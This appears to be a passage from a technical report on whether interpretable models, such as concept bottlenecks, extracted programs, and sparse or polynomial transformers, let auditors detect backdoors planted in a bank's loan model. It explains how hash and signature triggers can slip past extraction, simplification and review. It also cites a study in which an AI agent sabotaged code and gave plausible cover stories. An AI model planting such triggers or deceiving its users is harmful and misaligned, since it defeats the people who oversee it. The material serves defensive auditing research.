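In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage and still get much worse when a user corrects a concept, with no upper limit on the possible increase in squared error. They substantially reduced this harm by also penalizing any increase in error as more concepts are corrected. This helps a user who corrects a few ordinary mistakes, but the penalty is also averaged over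 the training data.

### The network that supplies the concepts

Eliminating leakage would still leave g unaudited. In the bird experiments of Havasi and colleagues, g was Inception v3, a deep image network that they adapted to predict concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues used several methods to highlight the parts of a photograph that influenced each concept. For "leg color", none highlighted the bird's leg, even when g and f were trained separately. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that the highlighting methods may be unsuitable for these models.

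Snoogle can put the hash or signature check from earlier sections inside g. When the trigger is present, g outputs a steady income and no missed payments, and f correctly approves the applicant described by those concepts. Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this, because forcing an approval takes only one bit.

Hard concepts offer some protection because the trigger has to produce a false statement that a person can check. A loan officer who compares "steady income: yes" with the payslips can catch the trigger at run time without knowing how it works. But Verghese and colleagues point out that a model may have hundreds of concepts, and users can't be expected to verify them all. If the loan officer checked every concept on every application, the bank could enter the officer's answers directly into f and would not need g.

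The same problem arose when a linear model's inputs included tampered cosine features or the result of a hash check. A readable part helps an auditor only if each of its inputs either can be checked or can carry only a limited amount of information. A limit of k bits leaves at most 2ᵏ cases to examine. Examining them can rule out decisions that f never makes, but it can't ensure that g selects the right case.

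The bank can get a stronger guarantee by replacing some of g's outputs with facts it can verify. Suppose f refuses anyone with five missed payments, whatever the values of the other concepts. If the bank takes the number of missed payments from its own records, no trigger in the scanned documents can get such an applicant a loan. This guarantee doesn't hold if g reads the number from the scan.

### Prototypes and attention

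Some image models explain a decision by showing a prototype, a stored example that resembles part of the input. For example, a bird's wing might be matched to the wing of a known cardinal. But the model measures resemblance by comparing embeddings from a deep network, so two images can match for reasons unrelated to what a person sees. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues could exploit this. A person comparing the images might notice a bad match, but if the match looked good, they could not tell which features had produced it.

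The weights in a transformer's attention heads are another common form of explanation. The words with the largest weights aren't necessarily the reasons for a decision, because earlier layers may have moved information between positions. A large weight on the word "salary" could therefore reflect information from elsewhere in the application. Espinosa Zarlenga cites three studies from 2019 as strong evidence that attention weights don't, in general, faithfully reflect how a model reaches its decisions.

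## Formulas and programs in place of weights

A bank could also ask Snoogle for a formula or a short program instead of a network. Unlike a concept bottleneck, a formula that reads the application directly has no opaque network supplying its inputs. Software can prove facts about formulas and programs.

### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of examples. Ordinary regression fixes the form of the formula, such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and adjusts only the numbers, while symbolic regression also chooses the form. A typical method maintains a population of candidate formulas, changes them at random, swaps parts between them, and keeps those that are short and have small errors.

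Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, used symbolic regression to read a small transformer. They trained it to compute the XOR of two bits x and y, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise, and designed it so that each arithmetic unit takes only two numbers as input. From one unit's recorded inputs and outputs, the search found

v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61.

The final layer computes −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.10y + 0.07y, where y appears twice because the network fetched it twice. This expands to about 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01, which Zhang and colleagues simplify to x + y − 2xy. That formula equals XOR for all four combinations of bits.

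The search is feasible because the unit has only two inputs. There are about 2.8 million ways to apply five arithmetic operations to two inputs, but about 10²¹ ways to apply ten operations to ten inputs, even without constants. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (Martinek, 2025) reports that one leading package recovered 44.7% of the known scientific formulas in a benchmark and another recovered 69.4%.

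These rates depend on what counts as recovery. *ERBench* (2026) accepts a formula that differs from the true one by a constant offset, but in a loan model such an offset could change who gets approved. A search can also miss an input. In an example from *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* (2025), the widely used tool PySR returned a formula containing only one of the true formula's two inputs.

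### Searching for a program

Program synthesis is a search for code that matches given examples or meets a specification. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, let a neural network do the searching and then extracted the code from it. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and keep a list of numbers as memory. For the addition of two binary numbers, their method worked as follows:

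1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one that makes no mistakes in testing.
2. Record its memory after every step. The recorded states formed four tight clusters, which is enough to represent two bits.
3. Make a table that shows which cluster follows from each cluster and each pair of input bits.
4. Try all 24 ways of labeling the clusters with two bits, and keep the labeling that gives the shortest program.

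The result was the method that children learn for adding by hand:

```
carry = 0
for each pair of bits (s, t), starting with the lowest:
    output s XOR t XOR carry
    carry = 1 if s + t + carry > 1, otherwise 0
```

Two papers from 2026 extended program extraction to transformers:

| Work | Type of network | Tasks solved | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Recurrent | 32 of 62 | No errors in testing |
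| Zhang and colleagues | Transformer designed for extraction | 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers | No errors in testing |
| Huang and colleagues | Small standard transformer | 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, 9 of 17 formal languages | Same output as the network on 90% of random inputs |

The percentages aren't comparable, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that their formulas could not express. The 2024 method solved 21 of the same 24 tasks. The newer method also handles quantities that vary continuously, such as the height of a falling object.

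### What extraction leaves out

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, first translate the whole network into a program, then remove every part that makes little difference on sample inputs. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace the network's normalization steps. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a text, removing these parts shortened the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

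If Snoogle had planted a hidden behavior in that network, the 16-million-line program would contain it. The three-line program almost certainly would not, because a behavior that appears only on a trigger doesn't affect the network's outputs on the samples. This is useful if the bank runs the short program instead of the network, since extraction has then removed the behavior without anyone detecting it. But if the bank keeps the network and uses the short program to explain it, the explanation omits the behavior the auditor is looking for.

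Extraction can be exact when the network was originally written as a program. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, November 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in one such network were nonzero. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the network into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

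Ordinary trained networks were much harder to read. Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. They gave Astra the weights of this model and a clean one, and told it only that one was poisoned. Astra picked the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison was present throughout training and in 7 of 10 when it came at the end, but it never found the keyword. Astra correctly told a backdoored add-on for a language model from a harmless one in 30 of 64 runs, no better than guessing.

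### How much a short text can hide

A description of L bits can take at most 2ᴸ forms, so it can carry at most L bits of secret information. This limits how much harder the auditor's task can be than Snoogle's. Suppose Snoogle uses a random procedure that produces a program and a trigger for it. An auditor who knows the procedure can rerun it until it produces the same program, and the new trigger will also work on Snoogle's program.

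A program that appears with probability p takes 1/p reruns on average to reappear. The average over all the programs Snoogle might have delivered is the sum of p × 1/p, which equals the number of possible programs and is therefore at most 2ᴸ. For L = 40 that is about a trillion reruns, which is feasible if each run is quick.

A program can be short enough to read in a minute and still hide a trigger that nobody can find. The hash check from the first section, for example, needs only a call to a standard hash function and a 256-bit target, which is 64 characters in hexadecimal and fits on one line of code.

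The number of lines therefore matters less than the number of bits Snoogle can choose freely. The unsimplified XOR formula has eight constants, which could hold 256 bits in total at 32 bits each. If they were rounded to two decimals and limited to values between −10 and 10, they could hold about 88 bits. The simplified formula has only one constant, −2, and the task determines its value.

The spare bits in the XOR formula are harmless because there are only four possible inputs and the formula never uses the individual digits of its constants. In a larger program, an auditor could prevent such use by restricting the language. If every quantity has a type, such as dollars or years, and no operation converts a dollar amount into a row of bits, the program can't compute a conventional hash of the application. But a program can still extract the bits if the language has enough arithmetic and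 comparisons, so the restriction must cover those operations too.

Simplification also makes suspicious constants easier to notice. Michaud and colleagues extracted two programs that add the last five numbers in a list. One starts with the values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 in its five variables and updates them with further unexplained constants. The other, extracted after they simplified the network, stores the last five numbers and adds them.

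### What software can check

For a formula with yes/no inputs, deciding whether any input produces a forbidden output is the satisfiability problem (SAT). SAT is NP-complete, but modern solvers handle many formulas with huge numbers of variables. Given the intended function, a solver would immediately find the exception in Read's formula from the section on decision trees, but it would not find the trigger of a hash check.

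Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether a formula over the real numbers equals zero everywhere, if the formula can include sines and a few other standard functions.

No algorithm can check programs in general either. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For any program P, one can write a loan model that runs P and then approves everybody. The model approves somebody only if P stops, so an algorithm that could always detect whether a model approves anybody could also decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

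Rice's theorem doesn't apply to programs that always stop within a fixed number of steps and read inputs of a fixed size. An auditor can in principle try every input to such a program. The extracted adder, for instance, takes two ten-bit numbers, so there are only about a million cases. For longer inputs, the auditor can write out every repetition of each loop, translate the result into one large formula and give it to a SAT solver. The solver can always find an answer eventually, but this can take far too long.

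### Malicious code that passed review

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a backdoor that no reader of the source code could find. He altered a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, in two ways. It added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program, and it added both alterations again whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, and the backdoor would survive in the machine code.

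David A. Wheeler later developed a way to detect this. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and compilation always gives the same result, the final machine code should match it bit for bit.

The Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to hide malicious behavior in source code that looked innocent. In the 2015 contest, the code had to compare radiation measurements from nuclear warheads. The winning entry used a type name that meant a 32-bit number in one file and a 64-bit number in another, so one part of the program misread the data from the other. Each file looked correct by itself. A language that checked types across files would have rejected the program.

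In 2024, an attacker added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, after spending about two years gaining its maintainer's trust. The attacker disguised the malicious code as test data and included the script that activated it only in the release packages, not in the public source repository. The backdoor affected remote logins on some Linux systems and ran only commands signed with the attacker's secret key, much like the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

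### How often people and tools find planted flaws

Experiments confirm that people often miss malicious code. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, more than 100 participants spent around five hours on a programming task with an AI agent that sabotaged it, and 94% failed to notice the sabotage. They reviewed little of the code, trusted the agent too much and accepted its plausible cover stories.

AI systems have done better on ordinary security flaws. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, seven AI-driven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). But *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organizers modeled most of the flaws on past bugs, and that a system could prove a flaw by finding an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave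 visibly. That kind of proof wouldn't work for a loan program that approves the wrong applicant, because the program doesn't crash.

Backdoors in compiled programs were harder to find. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents standard tools for analyzing machine code. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. In one case it found the seven added lines, which ran any command that arrived in a network message, but decided they were probably a legitimate feature and never checked where the command came from.

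Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* found that AI models reported nonexistent problems in clean programs 28% of the time. One version of GPT-5.2 detected 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. All these models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones probably do better.

Hidden behaviors are easier to detect when an auditor can compare two versions of a program. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that runs the new version on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes. Lily records which services each run requests from the operating system, such as opening a file. It raises an alarm when the new version makes a combination of requests that is unusual for it and that the old version doesn't make on the same input.

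Lily detected backdoors in 90% of tests on individual code changes, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, and in 83% of tests on whole releases, with a false alarm rate of 4.3%. But if one release in 10,000 contained a backdoor, Lily would raise about 520 false alarms for each backdoor it detected.

Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks. In one of them, the 2011 attack on the file server vsFTPd, anyone who logged in with the username ":)" got full control of the machine. Automatically generated inputs can include a two-character trigger, but they would never include a valid digital signature like the one the XZ backdoor required. Lily also monitors only for unusual requests to the operating system, so it would miss a backdoor that just changes "refuse" to "approve".

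### Proof against a specification

The bank can require Snoogle to prove that its program has no triggers, instead of searching for them. A specification states precisely what a program must do on every permitted input, and a proof assistant is software that checks each step of a proof that the program meets its specification. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only a single method that works for all programs, and Snoogle can write its program so that a proof is possible.

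Michaud and colleagues proved in this way that their extracted adder is correct for binary numbers of any length, not just those tested. Such a proof can use a fact that stays true throughout the loop. After i steps, the output so far plus carry × 2ⁱ equals the sum of the two numbers formed by the first i bits of each input. At each step, the input bits s and t satisfy s + t + carry = output bit + 2 × new carry, so if the equality holds before the step, it also holds after it.

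Labor used to be the main obstacle to such proofs. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of C code, took about 20 person-years, and Michaud and colleagues still wrote their much smaller proof by hand. As of late 2026, AI systems can write long machine-checked proofs within days. The bank doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if it was Snoogle's own AI, because the proof assistant checks every step. The bank still has to read the specification and any assumptions, and check that the proof concerns the program it will run.

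The specification is now the harder part. "The output is the sum of the inputs" fully describes an adder, but nobody can write down the right decision for every loan applicant. If the bank could, it would not need a trained model. It can still require particular properties:

1. The program never approves anyone with five or more missed payments.
2. The cents in the requested amount never affect the decision.
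3. A higher income never turns an approval into a refusal.

If Snoogle's hash check approves a secret applicant with five missed payments, the first property is false, so no valid proof of it exists. Snoogle could instead check a hash of only the applicant's name, and force an approval only for people with fewer than five missed payments. All three properties could then be true. The bank can prevent this by also requiring that the name never affect the decision, but it can't require the same of income or debt, which have to affect it.

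A specification can also omit effects outside the program's main task. The XZ library still compressed files correctly, so a proof of correct compression would not have revealed the backdoor. To reveal it, the specification would also have had to forbid the library from interfering with other software.

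## How accurate the auditable classes are

Nobody can write a full specification for lending, so the bank still has to train a model. It will choose an auditable one only if the loss in accuracy is tolerable. That loss depends mostly on the type of data. It can disappear for tables with meaningful columns, such as income and debt, but it is large for images. For language, researchers have built models that are easier to read, but none whose weights let an auditor prove that a hidden behavior is absent.

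Being able to read a model is different from being able to prove things about its behavior. A short list of rules can allow both, because a person can follow it and a procedure can compute its worst case. A certified image network has provable guarantees, but nobody can interpret its millions of weights.

### Tables

*TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, compares 16 types of model on 51 small to medium-sized real tabular datasets. Boosted trees were long the standard choice for such data. TabArena found that recent neural networks do as well or better, as do tabular models pretrained on many other tables. Combining several models can greatly improve accuracy.

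These results make the auditor's position worse. Current solvers can check many boosted ensembles exactly, but pretrained tabular models are usually transformers, and auditing a combination of models requires analyzing all of them together.

Simpler models are less accurate when the data contain patterns they can't express. Suppose a loan is risky if exactly one of two conditions holds and safe otherwise. An additive model can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a tree with four leaves can classify all of them. But if 20 answers each add a little to the risk, a tree needs a huge number of leaves to add them up, whereas an additive model can do so directly.

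Some models decide some cases with short rules and leave the rest to an opaque model. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) reports that accuracy typically falls as the rules decide more of the cases. The opaque model can't affect any case the rules decide, so the bank gets a firm guarantee for those applicants. But Snoogle's customers can try to fill in their forms so that the rules pass them on to the opaque model.

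### The dispute over a trade-off

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy generally requires complexity, a problem he called the Occam dilemma. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known opponent of this view. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) supports her with the experience of Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley tried many ways to make the models more complex, but none improved accuracy. The additive models did better than the opaque ones, possibly because they were easier to troubleshoot. More recent experiments with newer FICO data also showed no trade-off.

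Noise helps to explain this. If 80% of applicants with identical records repay their loans, every model will be wrong about at least 20% of them, which leaves a complex model little to gain. Many different models then come close to the best possible accuracy. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. When the set is large, it often includes a simple model. But it also gives a dishonest supplier many similarly accurate models to choose from, so the bank can learn little from good accuracy about which one it has received.

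Hoadley's experience also suggests that medium-sized trees with an additive model in each leaf are both accurate and auditable. For each leaf, an auditor can restrict each input to the range that leads to that leaf, find the highest value of each input's curve within that range, and add up those values. With 50 leaves and 20 inputs, that means finding 1,000 maxima.

The main reply to Rudin's side concerns its scope. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) agrees that interpretable models can be highly accurate, but notes that the evidence comes particularly from tabular data. A column such as "missed payments" already summarizes a long history in a form people understand, whereas an image model has to work out the useful features from pixels.

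*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) goes further than Rudin, arguing that the trade-off arises only because designers treat explanation and prediction as separate goals. In its approach, a language model produces explanations that guide predictions, which improves accuracy. But a helpful explanation doesn't limit what the model might do on a rare input, so this result is of little use against hidden behavior.

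A bank can measure the accuracy gap on its own data without settling the general dispute. If two models disagree about one applicant in ten, the bank can detect a difference in accuracy of more than about 0.6 percentage points with 10,000 past loans.

### Images

For networks with a Lipschitz bound, the usual measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose classification provably stays the same under any change up to a given size. The true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under the best known attacks, as *LiST* (2026) explains.

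*LipNeXt* (2026) gives results for two earlier networks on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The lengths are straight-line distances, with each color value running from 0 to 1:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
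| BRONet (2025) | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |

Ordinary networks commonly exceed 60% on these photographs, so the certified networks are around 20 percentage points less accurate before any attack. The guarantees also cover only tiny changes. Each photograph has 12,288 color values, and a change of length 0.14 spread evenly over them alters each by about a third of a step on the 255-step brightness scale. Turning a 3 × 3 pixel patch from black to white is a change of length 5.2, about 12 times the largest radius in the table.

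The smallest radius is still enough to stop a digital signature hidden in the least significant bits. For 29% of the test photographs, BRONet therefore gives a correct answer that such a trigger provably can't change. The proof covers only this kind of trigger and only those photographs.

The gap is closing slowly. BRONet improved on LiResNet at every radius without losing accuracy on unaltered images, and LipNeXt extended the approach to networks with billions of parameters. But with additional generated training images, larger versions of LipNeXt became more accurate on unaltered images while their certified accuracy fell. According to *LiST*, a rigid Lipschitz bound often prevents a network from producing the large margins that certificates require.

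Concept bottlenecks, by contrast, lose accuracy because the list of concepts omits useful information. This is why the leaky model in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment was so much more accurate than the one with little or no leakage. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off in language models.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses captions instead of a fixed list of concepts. An existing image-and-language model writes several captions for each picture, and a separate text model labels the picture using only those captions. A person can compare the captions with the picture, which makes run-time checks easier. But the captioning model is a large opaque network, so the method offers no proof that a trigger can't produce a false caption.

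### Language models with a simpler structure

Researchers have tried three main ways to make language models easier to analyze. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues set most of a model's weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Logan Riggs replaced nearly all the usual nonlinear functions with multiplication (in the blog post *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues made the last step of a model add up contributions from concepts, many of them named (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026).

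| Approach | Largest scale | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Gao and colleagues | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model with similar ability |
| Polynomial, Riggs | About 500 million parameters | About 4% more training batches to reach the same loss |
| Concept-based, Madsen and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | A small offset that did not grow with compute |

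"Loss" here measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and a dense model is one without forced zeros.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, so a person has a better chance of tracing what it does.

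For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, researchers looked for the part of the model that performs it by removing as many units as they could while keeping the loss on that task low. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects that a string has opened, another records the type of quotation mark, and an attention head copies that type to the end of the string.

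Reading a circuit also helped with trigger search. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average, and they confirmed that the full model failed on long nested lists. They could also cause an error by placing an unmatched bracket in a comment. The dilution attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. Nobody had planted these faults, and the researchers found them by understanding the mechanism instead of by random testing. But each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day of work, and they had picked circuits that looked simple.

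A small circuit can also misrepresent the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then tested the circuit-finding method on a nonsense task: answering "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule.

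In another test, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences about two people. The method looked for circuits using only sentences where the two people had different genders. Many of the circuits it found failed completely when both had the same gender, while the full model was right 81% of the time. An auditor who trusted such a circuit would be wrong about the model's behavior outside the examples used to find it, which is where a trigger would be. The post attributes the problem to the method for finding circuits and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

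Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of circuits. For each sampled weight, they set it to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to predict those places. They counted a weight as explained only if its program held up on new text. By this test, they explained 15% and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

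Sparsity makes weights easier to interpret, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable explanation. The test also identifies a weight's purpose from its effect on ordinary text, so a weight that matters only when a rare trigger appears would seem to do nothing.

In a comment titled *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao said that weight sparsity comes at a "terrible cost" in training. However, *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) found that when training data are limited, sparse models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations. That work aimed at efficiency rather than at circuits people can follow. The efficiency gap between interpretable sparse models and dense ones shows little sign of closing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still described the compute required and the limit of tens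 of millions of nonzero weights as unsolved problems.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) breaks an existing model's weights into sparse factors without training a second network. Both approaches could help people study large models, but the dense model is still the one in use, so the auditor has to show that the sparse version includes all of the dense model's behavior.

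### Bilinear and other polynomial networks

A standard network layer computes weighted sums and then applies a function such as ReLU. A bilinear layer computes two sets of weighted sums, Wx and Vx, and multiplies them entry by entry. Each output is then a quadratic polynomial of the inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use standard linear algebra to rewrite it as

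λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²,

where the vᵢ are patterns at right angles to one another and the λᵢ are their strengths. The patterns come directly from the weights, without any test inputs.

If the input can be any real vector of length at most 1, the highest possible output is the largest λᵢ (or zero if none is positive), and the matching pattern is the input that produces it. An auditor can therefore solve trigger search exactly for one such layer. With yes/no inputs the problem becomes NP-hard, because maximizing a quadratic polynomial over them includes the maximum cut problem as a special case. A second bilinear layer raises the degree to 4, and maximizing a polynomial of degree 4 is NP-hard in general, even over real vectors of limited length.

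Pearce and colleagues tested their method on a puzzle in which a classifier labels handwritten digits by comparing them with a secret picture. They trained a bilinear network on this task, and the one pattern that stood out in its weights was the secret picture. Other researchers had solved the original puzzle, which used a different kind of network, but they needed the dataset and a hint.

Pearce et al. (2024), in *Weight-Based Decomposition*, report that language models with bilinear layers reached the same loss as those with standard layers after equal training time, and a slightly higher loss after equal data. They also converted TinyLlama, an existing language model with 1.1 billion parameters, to bilinear layers by training it further.

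Riggs also replaced the attention mechanism. Allowing for differences in speed and size, Riggs estimates that the resulting model performs between 15% worse and 10% better than a standard transformer. This is the smallest gap among the three approaches, but the evidence comes from a few training runs far below the scale of current leading models. The polynomial versions did much worse in smaller models, perhaps because Riggs started from settings that other developers had tuned for standard transformers of that size.

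A model can be in polynomial form without anybody understanding it. In *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models*, Riggs reports being unable to interpret even a polynomial transformer the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters.

Comparing two polynomial models is easier. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compute a similarity score from the weights alone. The score is 1 exactly when one model's outputs are a fixed positive multiple of the other's on every input. They trained an image classifier to read any house number with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparisons on ordinary images missed the change, but the new score revealed it and showed that it affected the digit 9.

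This makes model-level detection easier for an auditor who has a clean version of the model, such as one saved before an outside company fine-tuned it. The auditor still has to judge whether a small difference is harmless. Suppose Snoogle takes a model whose outputs are typically around 1 and adds the polynomial from an earlier section, which cubes the sum of 10,000 inputs and divides by a billion. If the polynomial is uncorrelated with the model's outputs, the similarity score falls only to about 0.99999 because it weights inputs by a bell curve, even though the output rises by 1,000 when every input is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning could easily change the score more than that. An auditor can therefore conclude very little from a score near 1, although a score of exactly 1 proves that at most the scale has changed.

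Polynomials also allow more exact explanations of single answers. *Reading Why* (2026) describes a polynomial text classifier that divides its score among the input words, so their contributions add up exactly to the score. It was about 79% accurate. A version with one standard nonlinear component was 77.1% accurate, its contributions no longer added up to the score, and they agreed less well with human judgments. These explanations could help someone examine a suspicious input, but they don't show what the model would do on a different one.

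### Language models built on named concepts

Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, which adds a concept bottleneck just before a transformer's final layer. The bottleneck makes the model's internal state the sum of three parts: named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and a remainder. Because the final layer is linear, each part's contribution to the choice of a word can be calculated exactly. To get enough labels, they built a system that labeled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 named concepts. The final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

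To measure the penalty at equal compute, they trained smaller models with and without this extra step, over a thousandfold range of compute. The penalty didn't grow with scale. However, the concept library makes up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4% of Steerling-8B, so it hurts the performance of the smallest models most and makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

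Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Steerling-8B scored 46.4%, while four of the six scored about 64% to 66%. The results show that a concept-based model can work at this scale, but the models it was compared with date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far behind today's best.

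On average, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the size of the contributions, but this includes the unnamed concepts. The measure is also a poor guide to rare inputs, on which the unnamed concepts or the remainder could determine the answer. Even a score of 100% wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because the transformer that activates the concepts is still opaque.

The design lets users strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. This could help mitigate a hidden behavior if someone knew which concept it used. Madsen and colleagues demonstrate control over known concepts, which is easier than making an unknown behavior harmless.

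### Letting an opaque model write the auditable one

The bank could also use a powerful opaque model to write a simple one, then deploy only the simple one. A trigger in the large model then matters only if that model writes a hidden behavior into the simple one, where an auditor has a chance to find it. The simple model also doesn't have to reproduce everything the large one does, whereas a program extracted from the large model would have to if the bank kept using that model.

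*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) builds a list of rules by repeatedly giving a coding model some labeled examples and asking it for the next rule. On tabular data, the resulting rules are competitive with those from the best specialized methods and often better, especially when there are few examples. On text, they outperform them by large margins. This is good evidence that rule-based models are improving, but matching other rule learners doesn't show that they match the best opaque models.

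In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), Poesia and Sampaio let a language model write small programs that compute features from raw data, such as text or images. A decision tree uses these features to make predictions, and the language model writes new ones whenever the tree needs to split a leaf. This could extend readable models beyond tables to raw data, where the main obstacle has been the lack of meaningful columns.

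Other researchers have tried the hybrid on practical decisions. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) calls a language model once to write rules for screening start-up founders, then tests them statistically. The finished program always gives the same answer for the same input and no longer needs the language model. *ADRD* (2025) has language models write decision trees as code for autonomous driving.

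The deployed model is auditable only if the bank restricts what the large model may write. Kumar and colleagues see an advantage in coding models not being limited to a narrow class of rules. For an auditor this is also a risk, because a rule that can contain any code can contain the hash check. Similarly, a small decision tree offers little protection if one of its features is an arbitrary program. The bank could keep the rules easy to check by allowing only comparisons between named columns and constants, but it would lose some of the flexibility that makes this approach promising for text and images.
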